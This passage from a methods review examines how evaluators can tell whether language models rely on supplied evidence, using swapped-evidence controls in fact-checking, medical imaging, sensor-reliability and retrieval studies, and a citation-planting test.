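Answers also change for other reasons, as the middle columns show. Reordering the same evidence changed between 6% and 20% of answers. For Llama on FEVER, changing which letter stood for which answer altered about as many answers as exchanging the evidence did, and on SciFact it altered more. A changed answer is therefore a weak sign that the model read the evidence, unless the evaluator also knows how often answers change when the evidence stays the same.

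### Verdicts based on other claims' evidence

Some systems still reach a verdict when they should abstain. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested this on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim comes with short question-and-answer pairs that record what the fact-checkers found. In the normal condition, a system received the claim's own pairs mixed with pairs about other claims. In the other condition, it received only pairs about other claims, usually eight.

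The donor items were fairly similar to the claim. The researchers ranked items by the words they shared with the claim, took at most one from each group of related claims, and left out items whose own claim was nearly the same. Each packet therefore mixed evidence from several donors. The researchers told the judges to use only the supplied data and not to fill gaps with "memorized world knowledge".

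Two of the systems were single judges, versions of Qwen 3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The other two were "Tribunals", in which several calls to a language model share the work:

1. Two proposers quote passages that they think support or refute the claim.
2. Software checks that each quotation really appears in the passage.
3. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing what the proposers said they showed.
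4. Software issues a verdict if the auditor's reading agrees with a proposer's and the finding passes some further rules. Otherwise the Tribunal abstains.

In the table below, "verdicts" excludes "not enough information". The last three columns describe the verdicts based on other claims' evidence.

| System | Verdicts with the claim's own evidence (correct) | Verdicts with other claims' evidence | Refuted / supported | Same verdict as with own evidence | Matches the fact-checkers |
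|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 203 (153) | 43 | 32 / 11 | 33 | 27 (63%) |
| 27B judge | 146 (118) | 21 | 14 / 7 | 17 | 17 (81%) |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 166 (130) | 38 | 25 / 13 | 25 | 28 (74%) |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 149 (118) | 25 | 18 / 7 | 24 | 19 (76%) |

Without the relevant evidence, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, and most of those verdicts were right. The fact-checkers had labelled 105 of the 300 claims supported, 105 refuted, 45 conflicting and 45 without enough evidence, so a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" on a random claim would be right 35% of the time. At that rate, the four systems would have given about 15, 7, 13 and 9 correct verdicts. They gave roughly twice as many, which is more than chance would produce.

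A stricter comparison assumes that the systems could identify which claims had a clear answer but then guessed between the two options at random, which would be right half the time. The 9B judge's 27 out of 43 is not clearly better than this, but the other three results are.

Pavlíček and colleagues think the donor items were often relevant to the claims, since the items were chosen for similarity. That may be right, but the models could also have remembered the story or judged the claim from its wording. An empty packet would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not include one. Most verdicts were the same as with the claim's own evidence, but this does not help much either, because the normal packets also contained items about other claims, and the same misleading item could have been in both.

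At least one verdict rested on irrelevant evidence. The claim was that "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". One item in the packet, about an unrelated news story, attributed a statement to a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted this as refuting the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine, so the software returned "refuted". The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation, and both single judges abstained.

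A Tribunal can't give a verdict without an exact quotation from the supplied material, yet the all-9B version gave almost as many verdicts from the wrong material as the 9B judge alone. The auditors did reject far more than usual, accepting 12% and 8% of the proposed findings, compared with about half when the packet contained the claim's own evidence.

The 27B judge gave half as many verdicts as the 9B judge, but it was also stricter when it had the right evidence. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence reported the sentences without naming the men. The 9B judge accepted this evidence as sufficient, but the 27B judge did not. Overall, counting correct abstentions, the 27B judge was right on 156 of the 300 claims and the 9B judge on 186.

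Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models did not distinguish the two situations and differed only in how readily they decide. This seems too harsh, because both judges abstained far more often without the right evidence, as they should have. The 9B judge's verdicts fell from 203 to 43 and the 27B judge's from 146 to 21. All the models were compressed to 4 bits and ran without a reasoning step, and the researchers had developed the prompts on the 9B model. Stronger systems might distinguish the two situations better.

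### Following the other candidate's evidence

*CellChain*'s drug task exchanges the sensitivity histories of two candidate cell models, so a model that relies on the histories should reverse its choice.

The benchmark has 240 pairs of candidates and presents each pair in both orders, so guessing gives 50%. *CellChain* also reports a simple rule that picks the candidate with the higher average sensitivity in its history. The rule is right 64.2% of the time. Barring ties, it must be right 35.8% of the time once the histories are exchanged. These are the rule's scores and those of some of the 18 models tested:

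| | Right histories | Exchanged histories |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 36.6% |
| Agents-A1 | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 59.8% |

Eleven of the 18 models scored between 58% and 64% with the right histories and between 34% and 39% with exchanged ones. This is stronger evidence that the models relied on the histories than a fall to 50% would be, because confusion or distraction could reduce a model to guessing but would not push its score below 50%. The open model gpt-oss-20b matched the simple rule in both conditions, so it may have done little more than compare averages.

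Llama 3.3 70B did better with the wrong histories. It was probably using the histories too, but interpreting their scale in reverse. The prompt gives the histories as percentiles, where a higher number means greater sensitivity, but it also explains that a lower value on the outcome measure means greater sensitivity. A model that mixed up the two would choose the wrong candidate when given the right histories. A negative correspondence effect can therefore come from a model that relies heavily on its evidence.

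The correspondence effect averages 13.0 points across models, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 24.5. This average hides most of the changes in individual predictions, since restoring the right histories changed 75.1% of them. With two candidates, nearly every change turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so restoring the histories must have corrected about 44% of predictions and spoiled about 31%. Some of these changes are noise, since reversing the order of the candidates changed 20.1% of predictions even with the right histories.

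It was sensible for the AI models to rely on the histories. The drug and the cell models were anonymous, so the AI models had no names to check. The other measurements in the prompt were little help, since AI models that saw them without any histories scored between 40.5% and 53.8%. A human expert given the same prompt might well have made the same mistakes.

### Medical images from the wrong patient

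In medicine, similar controls exchange images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaces a patient's radiograph with one from another patient and asks again whether a finding is present. In one version, the new radiograph has the same correct answer as the original, and in the other it has the opposite answer. Two rates summarize the results, both calculated only on questions that the model first answered correctly:

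- **Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR):** the percentage of answers that stay the same when the new image has the same correct answer.
- **Opposite-label flip rate (OFR):** the percentage of answers that change when the new image has the opposite correct answer.

The difference between the two kinds of change is

OFR − (100 − UAR).

Suppose 10% of answers change when the new image has the same correct answer, and 45% change when it has the opposite one. The result is 45 − 10 = 35 points. Subtracting the 10 accounts for answers that change just because the picture is different. The same method would work for the leases, with one donor lease that has the same notice period as the original and another with a different one.

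One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, received the images and answered "yes" to every question. It would score zero on this measure because its answers never change, but it would look correct on half of a balanced set of questions. After the opposite-answer swap, systems that used the image gave the right answer for the new radiograph on 59.9% to 68.7% of questions, compared with 40.7% to 57.2% for systems that ignored it. A later paper, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), reports that a language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that received the radiographs.

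The newest models can still go wrong when an image doesn't belong. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) gave three of them a medical photograph, either alone or with a radiograph. The radiograph pointed either to the same diagnosis as the photograph or to a different one. The table gives the rate of false positives, in which the model reports a condition that is absent:

| Model | Photograph alone → with matching radiograph | Photograph alone → with mismatched radiograph |
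|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% → 2.5% | 37.5% → 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10% → 7.5% | 35% → 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% → 17.5% | 25% → 45% |

The increase with mismatched radiographs was statistically significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not for Gemini 4 Argon. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases per condition. The rates for photographs alone differ between the two columns, so the columns probably used different cases, and subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of matching the radiograph to the case.

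As in Yoo's audit, the original material stayed in the prompt, so the models could have relied on the photograph. Instead, they tended to report that the photograph showed details that fitted the radiograph but were not there. The wrong evidence apparently also changed what they reported about the right evidence.

Older models missed most such mismatches. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could detect that an image did not fit the clinical text. Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of mismatches, Llama 3.2 Vision 15.3%, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. These models are well out of date, and the results for radiographs and photographs did not measure detection directly. Detection still matters because a model that misses the mismatch has no basis for abstaining.

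### How the prompt changes the result

An early text experiment shows how much the prompt matters. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B the top search result for a different question, which amounts to a wrong-case control. They used two prompts, one with worked examples that had no passages, and one with a useful passage for each example and a note that the evidence could help. Neither prompt included an instruction to abstain.

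| Question set | No passage | Random passage, examples without passages | Random passage, examples with useful passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 28.2 | 17.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 27.0 | 13.7 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 39.5 | 24.7 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 58.4 | 53.4 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 22.1 | 17.2 |

These are accuracy or similar scores out of 100. In every set, the model did worse with a random passage when the examples had taught it to expect useful ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it scored 41.0 and 39.0 with the right passage under the two prompts. The same model on the same questions therefore showed a correspondence effect of 12.8 points with one prompt and 21.8 with the other. Because the effect depends on the prompt as well as the model, an evaluator should test the prompt that users will get.

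Most of the model's wrong answers were not copied from the random passage. Yoran and colleagues examined errors on Natural Questions and found that the wrong answer appeared in the random passage 37% of the time, compared with 77% when the model was given low-ranked results for the right question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions take several steps, the model given random passages had no final answer after five steps in 37.0% of cases, usually because it got stuck in a loop. This happened in 0.4% of cases when it was given the top result for the right question.

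Training can remove much of the harm. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions, some with useful passages and some with poor or random ones. It then scored 33.8 on Natural Questions with a random passage, close to the 34.1 scored by a model trained and tested without passages. Newer models may have had similar training, which could be one reason they abstain or ignore irrelevant text more often.

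### Why the results differ so much

Instructions largely determine what a model does when it detects that the evidence is useless. Fasolino's model was instructed to abstain and did. Yoran and colleagues' model had no such instruction, so it answered and was often wrong. The two studies also used different models and questions, but the effect of the worked examples, measured with the model and questions held fixed, supports the same conclusion.

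If the model does answer, its prior knowledge limits how many answers can stay correct. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 38.4 on Natural Questions without a passage and still scored 33.6 with a random one, higher than the smaller model in either condition. In *CellChain*, prior knowledge was almost useless because the drug and cell models were anonymous.

How much of the case remains visible also matters. Yoo's auditor still had the law, and Mahadi and colleagues' models still had four of the five legal sections, so both could do well without using the replacement.

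The last factor is how visible the mismatch is. A passage about an unrelated topic is easy to reject, but an anonymous drug history offers almost no clue that it belongs to someone else. The React 365 passage was in between. It was plainly about something else, but the smaller auditor accepted it because it shared a number with the claim.

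## How much of a benefit would any case's evidence produce?

Another case's evidence can also raise a model's score. It may match the correct answer by chance, as when two leases have the same notice period. It may make the model more cautious, which raises the score when the cautious answer is correct. Fasolino's off-topic passages, which made the model abstain every time, would have looked very helpful on a test where abstaining was correct. Extra text can also change the form of an answer so that the scoring program recognizes it. An evaluator who compared only matched evidence with no evidence would attribute all these gains to the evidence's content.

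### A reliability note from another patient

Guo and colleagues gave language models a heart rhythm estimated from an optical pulse sensor, the kind used in smartwatches. The recordings came from a hospital database that also contained an electrocardiogram (ECG) for each patient, which served as the reference. The models never saw the ECG. They had to judge whether the sensor's rhythm was trustworthy or suspect, in two tasks designed to produce errors:

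- **Sensor task.** The sensor's rhythm looks regular but the ECG shows an irregular one, so the right answer is "suspect". Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trusted all 300 of these readings.
- **History task.** The sensor and the ECG both show a regular rhythm, so the right answer is "trustworthy", but the prompt describes a history of severe rhythm problems. Qwen3-8B had judged 297 readings correctly with a neutral history, and it got all 297 wrong with the severe one.

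The researchers then added a note about the sensor's reliability and asked the model for a new judgment. A separate program wrote the note from the sensor signal alone. The note contained a label, HIGH or LOW, the estimated probability that the reliability was low, and a fixed explanation. The matched note came from the same recording, and the wrong-case note came from another patient's recording. Everything else stayed the same, including the model's first answer.

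Let F be the fixed set of initial errors in one task. For a type of note e, the correct repair rate is

R(e) = (number of errors in F that the model corrects after note e) / (number of errors in F).

The evidence-specific repair margin is

R(matched) − R(wrong-case).

F contains only cases the model first answered wrong, so accuracy on F without a note is zero. The wrong-case repair rate on F therefore equals the presence effect, and the margin equals the correspondence effect. The presence effect here includes any benefit of asking the model again.

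Guo and colleagues tested a baseline note and an improved one, whose program had also learned to imitate a network that reads ECGs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on patients held back for the final test:

| Task | Note | Matched repair | Wrong-case repair | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Baseline | 40.1% | 18.4% | 21.7 |
| Sensor | Improved | 44.8% | 18.7% | 26.2 |
| History | Baseline | 94.4% | 78.6% | 15.8 |
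| History | Improved | 96.2% | 73.7% | 22.5 |

In the history task, the baseline note corrected 94.4% of the errors, but another patient's note corrected 78.6%, so the first figure alone does not show excellent use of evidence.

The improved note raised the margin in that task by 6.7 points, of which 1.8 came from more repair with matched notes and 4.9 from less repair with wrong-case notes. Guo and colleagues consider the margin more informative here because repair with matched notes was already near its maximum. That is reasonable for testing whether the model responds to the right patient's note, but a patient whose note is correctly matched benefits only from the 1.8 points. In the sensor task, the whole gain came from better repair with matched notes.

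A smaller experiment in the same study had no wrong-case notes, so its results are harder to interpret. Using a 1-to-5 scale, a clinician scored reports on 25 heart-rate readings, once without reliability information and once with it. The average score rose from 2.33 to 4.92 for the 12 misleading readings and from 3.62 to 4.77 for the 13 accurate ones. Some of this improvement might also have appeared with another patient's information.

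### Does caution explain the repairs?

Guo and colleagues use the margin to separate the use of matched evidence from "generic caution", the possibility that any note about reliability makes the model more careful. Such caution could explain some of the wrong-case repair in the sensor task, where the model has to become more suspicious, but in the history task it has to become less suspicious. If any note made the model cautious, another patient's note should have corrected many errors in the sensor task and few in the history task, but the opposite happened.

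The labels are a better explanation. Donors came from 3,733 test recordings whose reliability was clear from the ECG. A donor had to come from a different patient but could have either label. The sensor was reliable in 2,836 of these recordings (76%) and unreliable in 897 (24%). HIGH is the helpful label in the history task and LOW in the sensor task. If the notes had labelled every donor correctly, a model that always followed the label would have repaired about 76% of the errors in the history task and 24% in the sensor task. With the baseline note, Qwen3-8B repaired 78.6% and 18.4%.

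The match is only approximate evidence, because the notes show the program's estimate, not the ECG's actual label. The program's training gave extra weight to unreliable recordings, so it may well have written LOW on more than 24% of the notes. Guo and colleagues do not report how many donor notes carried each label.

One check doesn't require that number. Both tasks used the same pool of donors, and each label is right in exactly one task, so the two wrong-case repair rates should add up to about 100% for a model that always follows the label. The sum will be lower for a model that sometimes keeps its first answer despite a contrary label.

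| Model and note | Sensor task | History task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, baseline, test patients | 18.4% | 78.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, improved, test patients | 18.7% | 73.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, improved, validation patients | 15.9% | 74.7% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved, validation patients | 22.1% | 65.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.5, improved, validation patients | 14.2% | 63.7% | 77.9% |

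Qwen3-8B follows the label almost every time. GPT-5.5 seems less likely to change its first answer, although another patient's note still changed that answer in nearly two thirds of its history-task errors.

The sums are inconclusive, because a model that tended to answer "trustworthy" after any note, whatever the label, could also produce them. This is quite plausible in the history task, because the note is about the current reading and so may draw the model's attention away from the patient's history. But the note's content must matter to some extent, since matched notes repaired twice as many errors as wrong-case notes in the sensor task.

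The probability in the note may matter as well as the label. In one history-task example, the model accepted the reading after seeing the patient's own note, which was labelled HIGH and gave a 0.1465 probability of low reliability. When the model saw another patient's note, also labelled HIGH but with a probability of 0.3164, it still answered "suspect". This might help explain why the improved note led to less wrong-case repair. If the only change had been that the note carried the label LOW more often, wrong-case repair in the sensor task should have risen by about as much as it fell in the history task, but it rose by only 0.2 points.

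### How often a donor is right by chance

The same problem arises whenever there are only a few possible answers. Let q be the share of donors whose evidence points to the right answer for the case that receives it. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability a when the evidence points to it, and with probability b when the evidence points elsewhere. Then wrong-case accuracy is

W = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

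A model that always follows its evidence has a = 1 and b = 0, so W = q and its correspondence effect can't exceed 1 − q. If the labels in the history task were 76% HIGH, the maximum margin would be 24 points, and the improved note's 22.5 would be close to it. In the sensor task the maximum would be 76 points, so the margin there, 26.2, is larger but further from its maximum.

Suppose that 76 of 100 leases require two months' notice and the other 24 require one month. A system that copies the notice period from whatever lease it receives will be right for about 76% of the tenants with two-month leases and 24% of the others. Overall it will be right for

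0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64,

or 64% of tenants, with the wrong lease every time. In general, if donors come at random from the same set of cases and answer k has share pₖ, then q is the sum of the squares pₖ². That is 50% for two equally common answers, 25% for four, and close to zero for free-form answers such as names.

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) illustrates how much the answer format matters. Its check accepts an answer if enough answers recovered by a separate procedure match it. The study then paired the saved answers with recovered answers from other problems. The share accepted fell from 75.7% to about 1% in one set of problems, but only from 41.4% to 23.4% in a multiple-choice set, because letters often match by chance.

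The matched evidence may also point to the wrong answer. If m is the share of cases in which it points to the right one, and the model responds only to where the evidence points, then matched accuracy is M = m·a + (1 − m)·b, and

M − W = (m − q)(a − b).

The term a − b describes how strongly the model responds to its evidence, and m − q describes how much better the matched evidence is than a random donor's. A small correspondence effect may come from a small value of either term. In the sensor task, matched notes repaired fewer than half of the errors, probably because the notes themselves were often wrong. On validation data, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of regular rhythms, the program behind the baseline note caught only 37% of the hidden irregularities. Many matched notes were therefore probably labelled HIGH, and a model that followed them would have left the error uncorrected.

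### Separating donors by label

The remedy is to report donors with the right label and donors with the wrong label separately. Let S be the accuracy with another case's evidence that has the same label as the matched evidence, and D the accuracy when the label is different. If q is now the share of donors with the same label, then W = q·S + (1 − q)·D, and the correspondence effect splits into two parts:

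M − W = (M − S) + (1 − q)(S − D).

The first part is what the case's own evidence adds beyond a correct label. The second is the effect of the label, reduced by the share of donors that already have it. Two invented models show how much the overall figure can hide when q is 76%:

| | Matched (M) | Same label (S) | Different label (D) | All donors (W) | M − W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the label | 94 | 95 | 25 | 78 | 16 |
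| Model that mostly ignores the label | 94 | 80 | 73 | 78 | 16 |

Both models have the same correspondence effect, but the first relies almost entirely on the label. Switching the label from HIGH to LOW lowers its accuracy by 70 points. The second model loses only 7 points, so it must be responding mainly to something else, such as the exact probability or the arrival of a note.

Guo and colleagues recorded which donor each case received, so they could make this split without running any model again. They used a similar idea when training the program that writes the notes. One version learned from the ECG signals of another recording in the same category, such as "both regular". It scored 0.900 at distinguishing reliable from unreliable readings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version trained on the correct signals scored 0.904, and the baseline scored 0.893. Matching the category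 therefore accounted for perhaps two thirds of the improvement, although the differences are small and vary between training runs.

*Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (2026) found a larger difference between the two kinds of shuffle. The study trained models on recordings of patients paired with information about them. It shuffled this information among people with the same disease label in one version and among everyone in another. The same-label version scored 6.5 points higher at detecting COVID and 7.6 points higher at detecting cough, on the same scale stretched from 0 to 100. Comparing correct pairs only with fully shuffled ones would have mixed the benefit of the right label with the benefit of the right person.

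The chest X-ray study described earlier also chose replacement images by label, and the same approach would work for most yes-or-no questions. Excluding every donor that is right by chance, as Farmanfarmaian did for mathematics answers, works well when many answers are possible. With only two labels, it leaves only donors that point to the opposite answer. The control then measures how easily a model can be misled, and a model that follows its evidence will score zero.

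A model's output can also resemble the donor's evidence by chance. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) estimated how often this happens for a system that writes reports on chest X-rays with the help of reports on other X-rays. It took reports written without this help and compared them with the evidence the system would have received. The rate of false findings that also appeared in the evidence was 0.18. It was 0.76 when the system received relevant reports and 0.98 when it received mismatched ones, so coincidence explains little of the copying. Mismatched reports were also far worse than none for the overall clinical findings score, which was 0.402 with relevant reports, 0.201 with none and 0.043 with mismatched reports.

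### When random documents seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that irrelevant evidence can help. The researchers gave small models a passage containing the answer to a question and added random passages from Wikipedia. With the answer passage alone, Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Adding one random passage lowered this to 48.6%, but adding 14 raised it to 58.6%. Adding eight raised MPT 7B's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.1%. Llama 2 gained only when the answer passage was next to the question. When the random passages came between the two, Llama 2 did much worse, but MPT with eight random passages still rose to 30.4%.

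In a more realistic test, the prompt contained four passages from a search program. Llama 2 scored 18.7% with these alone, 25.3% with 15 random Wikipedia passages added, 26.3% with strings of random words added, and 27.9% with Reddit posts added. Random words contain no useful information, so the benefit must have come from something else. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text kept the model from concentrating its attention too narrowly, but said they had no definite explanation.

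The random passages were additions, not replacements, so this was not a wrong-case control. The result is still relevant to such a control because it suggests that any text might raise a score.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the result and traced much of it to badly formed answers. The original setup asked for at most five tokens, told the model to reply "NO-RES" if the answer was missing, and cut the reply off after 15 tokens. With this setup, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with the right passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. In 73.6% of the outputs behind the lower score, the model had written a placeholder, such as a row of underscores followed by a request to extract the answer, so the score had little to do with how well it read the passage.

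They then used the chat format the models were trained on, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" instruction. The table gives accuracy with the right passage alone, followed by accuracy with 14 random passages added:

| Model | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
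| Mistral 7B | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, random passages no longer helped any model. With a third prompt, which allowed the reply "Unsure about answer", Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from them, so the effect may not be entirely gone.

*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier attempt at replication, which added five irrelevant passages to five that contained the answer. Both correctness and citation quality fell, whether or not the added passages were similar to the question. But the added passages were placed between the ones containing the answer and the question. This makes the result less conclusive than it looks, because the original study had also found losses for Llama 2 in that arrangement.

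*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) found that adding meaningless strings of words to the right evidence raised average accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.7 points for Qwen2 7B. On one question set, the average gain across eight models was 7.5 points, but most of it came from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained 2.4 points on average. The questions had four options and the right evidence was in the prompt both times, so a score of 29.3% suggests that the model failed to answer in the expected form, much like Llama 3's placeholders. The paper lists more standardized answers among its explanations for the benefit. But when the researchers compared 100 cases by hand, they found little difference in format, which was better with the meaningless text in 26 cases and better without it in 23.

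An evaluator running a wrong-case control should count truncated, empty and malformed answers in every condition. If the no-evidence condition has far more of them, the presence effect partly measures whether the model produced a readable answer.

### How little matched evidence may add

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, compared retrieval with no retrieval on medical questions, using five open models and four collections of documents. On multiple-choice exams, supplying passages usually lowered accuracy:

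| Model | No passages | Best collection | Worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

On open-ended questions, the best collection raised the average score for overlap with the reference answer by at most 1.2 points out of 100. These models already knew most of the exam answers, so they had little room to improve. There was far more room for improvement on the multi-hop questions in *CUE-R*, where providing passages more than doubled correctness.

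The total effect can be near zero even if the models used the passages. The correspondence effect and the presence effect may both be near zero, or they may be large and cancel out. A smaller test suggests that they can cancel out. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 yes/no/maybe questions for which a judge model considered the retrieved passages sufficient. With one search method, these passages raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 41% to 66%, and mixing in 20 unrelated documents lowered it to 26%. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy fell from 38% to 35% with the passages alone and to 25% with the unrelated documents mixed in.

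Guessing among three options would give 33%, so scores of 25% and 26% suggest something besides lost information was involved, possibly malformed answers again. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that weak use of evidence is the main bottleneck, but acknowledge that they did not measure use directly. A wrong-case condition on the exam questions would help measure it. If Llama 3.1 8B still scored about 81% with passages retrieved for a different question, its answers would not depend on the content of the passages. If it scored 60%, the model would be relying on the right passages to avoid a much larger loss, even though it would do slightly better with no passages.

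## Do citations point to the passage that was used?

A model can base its answer on the evidence and still cite the wrong passage. Swapping all the evidence is a poor test for this because it removes the right passage along with the rest. Wallat and colleagues devised a much smaller change, the planting test, which leaves the supporting passage in the prompt and checks whether a few words placed elsewhere can shift the citation away from it.

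### How the planting test works

In the version that Khan and Bhuyan used, the test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The evaluator copies a few words from one of those sentences and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the same instructions, and the evaluator checks which passage the sentence now cites.

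Khan and Bhuyan asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon called "Christmas with the Joker" and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

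The cartoon summary with four stray words at the end is much worse evidence than the article. A model that chose citations based on which passage supports the sentence should have kept citing the article.

### The first results

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues reported results for Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. They took their questions from Natural Questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. Command R+ marks the exact words that a citation covers, usually only two to four tokens, and they copied these words into another document. How often the model then cited the altered document depended on which document they had chosen:

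| Altered document | Cited after the change |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is broader than its test supports. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited a document after it had been tampered with, under conditions chosen to encourage such citations. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

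The percentages also depend on which reruns the researchers counted. The altered random document was cited in 116 of 936 reruns, but that total excludes another 408 in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer. If those count as cases where the citation did not move, the rate is 116 of 1,344, or about 9%.

Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may have added a citation to the altered document while keeping the original citation. That would mislead a reader less than replacing the original. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is limited and call for stricter controls.

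### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan added such a control in September 2026. They define the attributable rate as

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control),

where the first term is how often the model cites the altered passage for the claim, and the second is how often it cites the same passage without the planted words.

The four models tested were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had built by training it further, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The questions came from four sets of about 500 each: Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID, which draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth, which draws on other web pages. Every model received the same passages and the same prompt, which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer.

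For the base model, the attributable rates in percentage points were:

| Question set | Words planted in a retrieved passage the answer did not cite | Words planted in a passage from another question | Words planted in a passage cited for a different sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

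The first column is their main measure. They describe it as roughly one cited sentence in seven on Wikipedia questions, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The last column is based on few cases, except for RAGTruth.

In the main measure, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so it reproduces the original answer. Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage because that answer did not cite it. Subtracting the control rate therefore changes nothing, and it can't show whether another small edit would also have moved the citation. They could have tested this by adding four words unrelated to the claim, but did not. They also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so some of the effect may come from position.

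A moved citation is also sometimes less serious than in the Heath Ledger example. For 186 of the 499 Natural Questions, all five passages came from one document, so the citation could only move to another part of that document.

### Why rates of 79% to 90% meant nothing

The control matters far more when the answer already cites the altered passage for a different sentence. If an evaluator counts a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the base model appears to be misled by the planted words 79% to 90% of the time.

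On Natural Questions, for example, the model cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 cases (84%). Without the planted words, it cited the passage in all 69, because the researchers had selected passages that the original answers cited. The attributable rate is therefore 84% − 100%, or about −16 points. The rate was negative on all four question sets, between −10 and −21 points, because the altered prompt sometimes led to a different answer that no longer used the passage.

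The rates in the last column above include only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words, which removes this problem. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the original statement, so their 55% is probably not the same artefact. But without a control run, it is hard to tell how much of that 55% the planted words caused.

### Agents rewarded for correct answers

The three search agents had learned through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether this also improves citations. They compared each agent with the base model:

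difference = Attr(agent) − Attr(base model).

A negative difference would mean that the agent's citations moved less often.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was reliably better than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8), and that result weakened under other ways of counting. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since an agent could earn the full reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cited.

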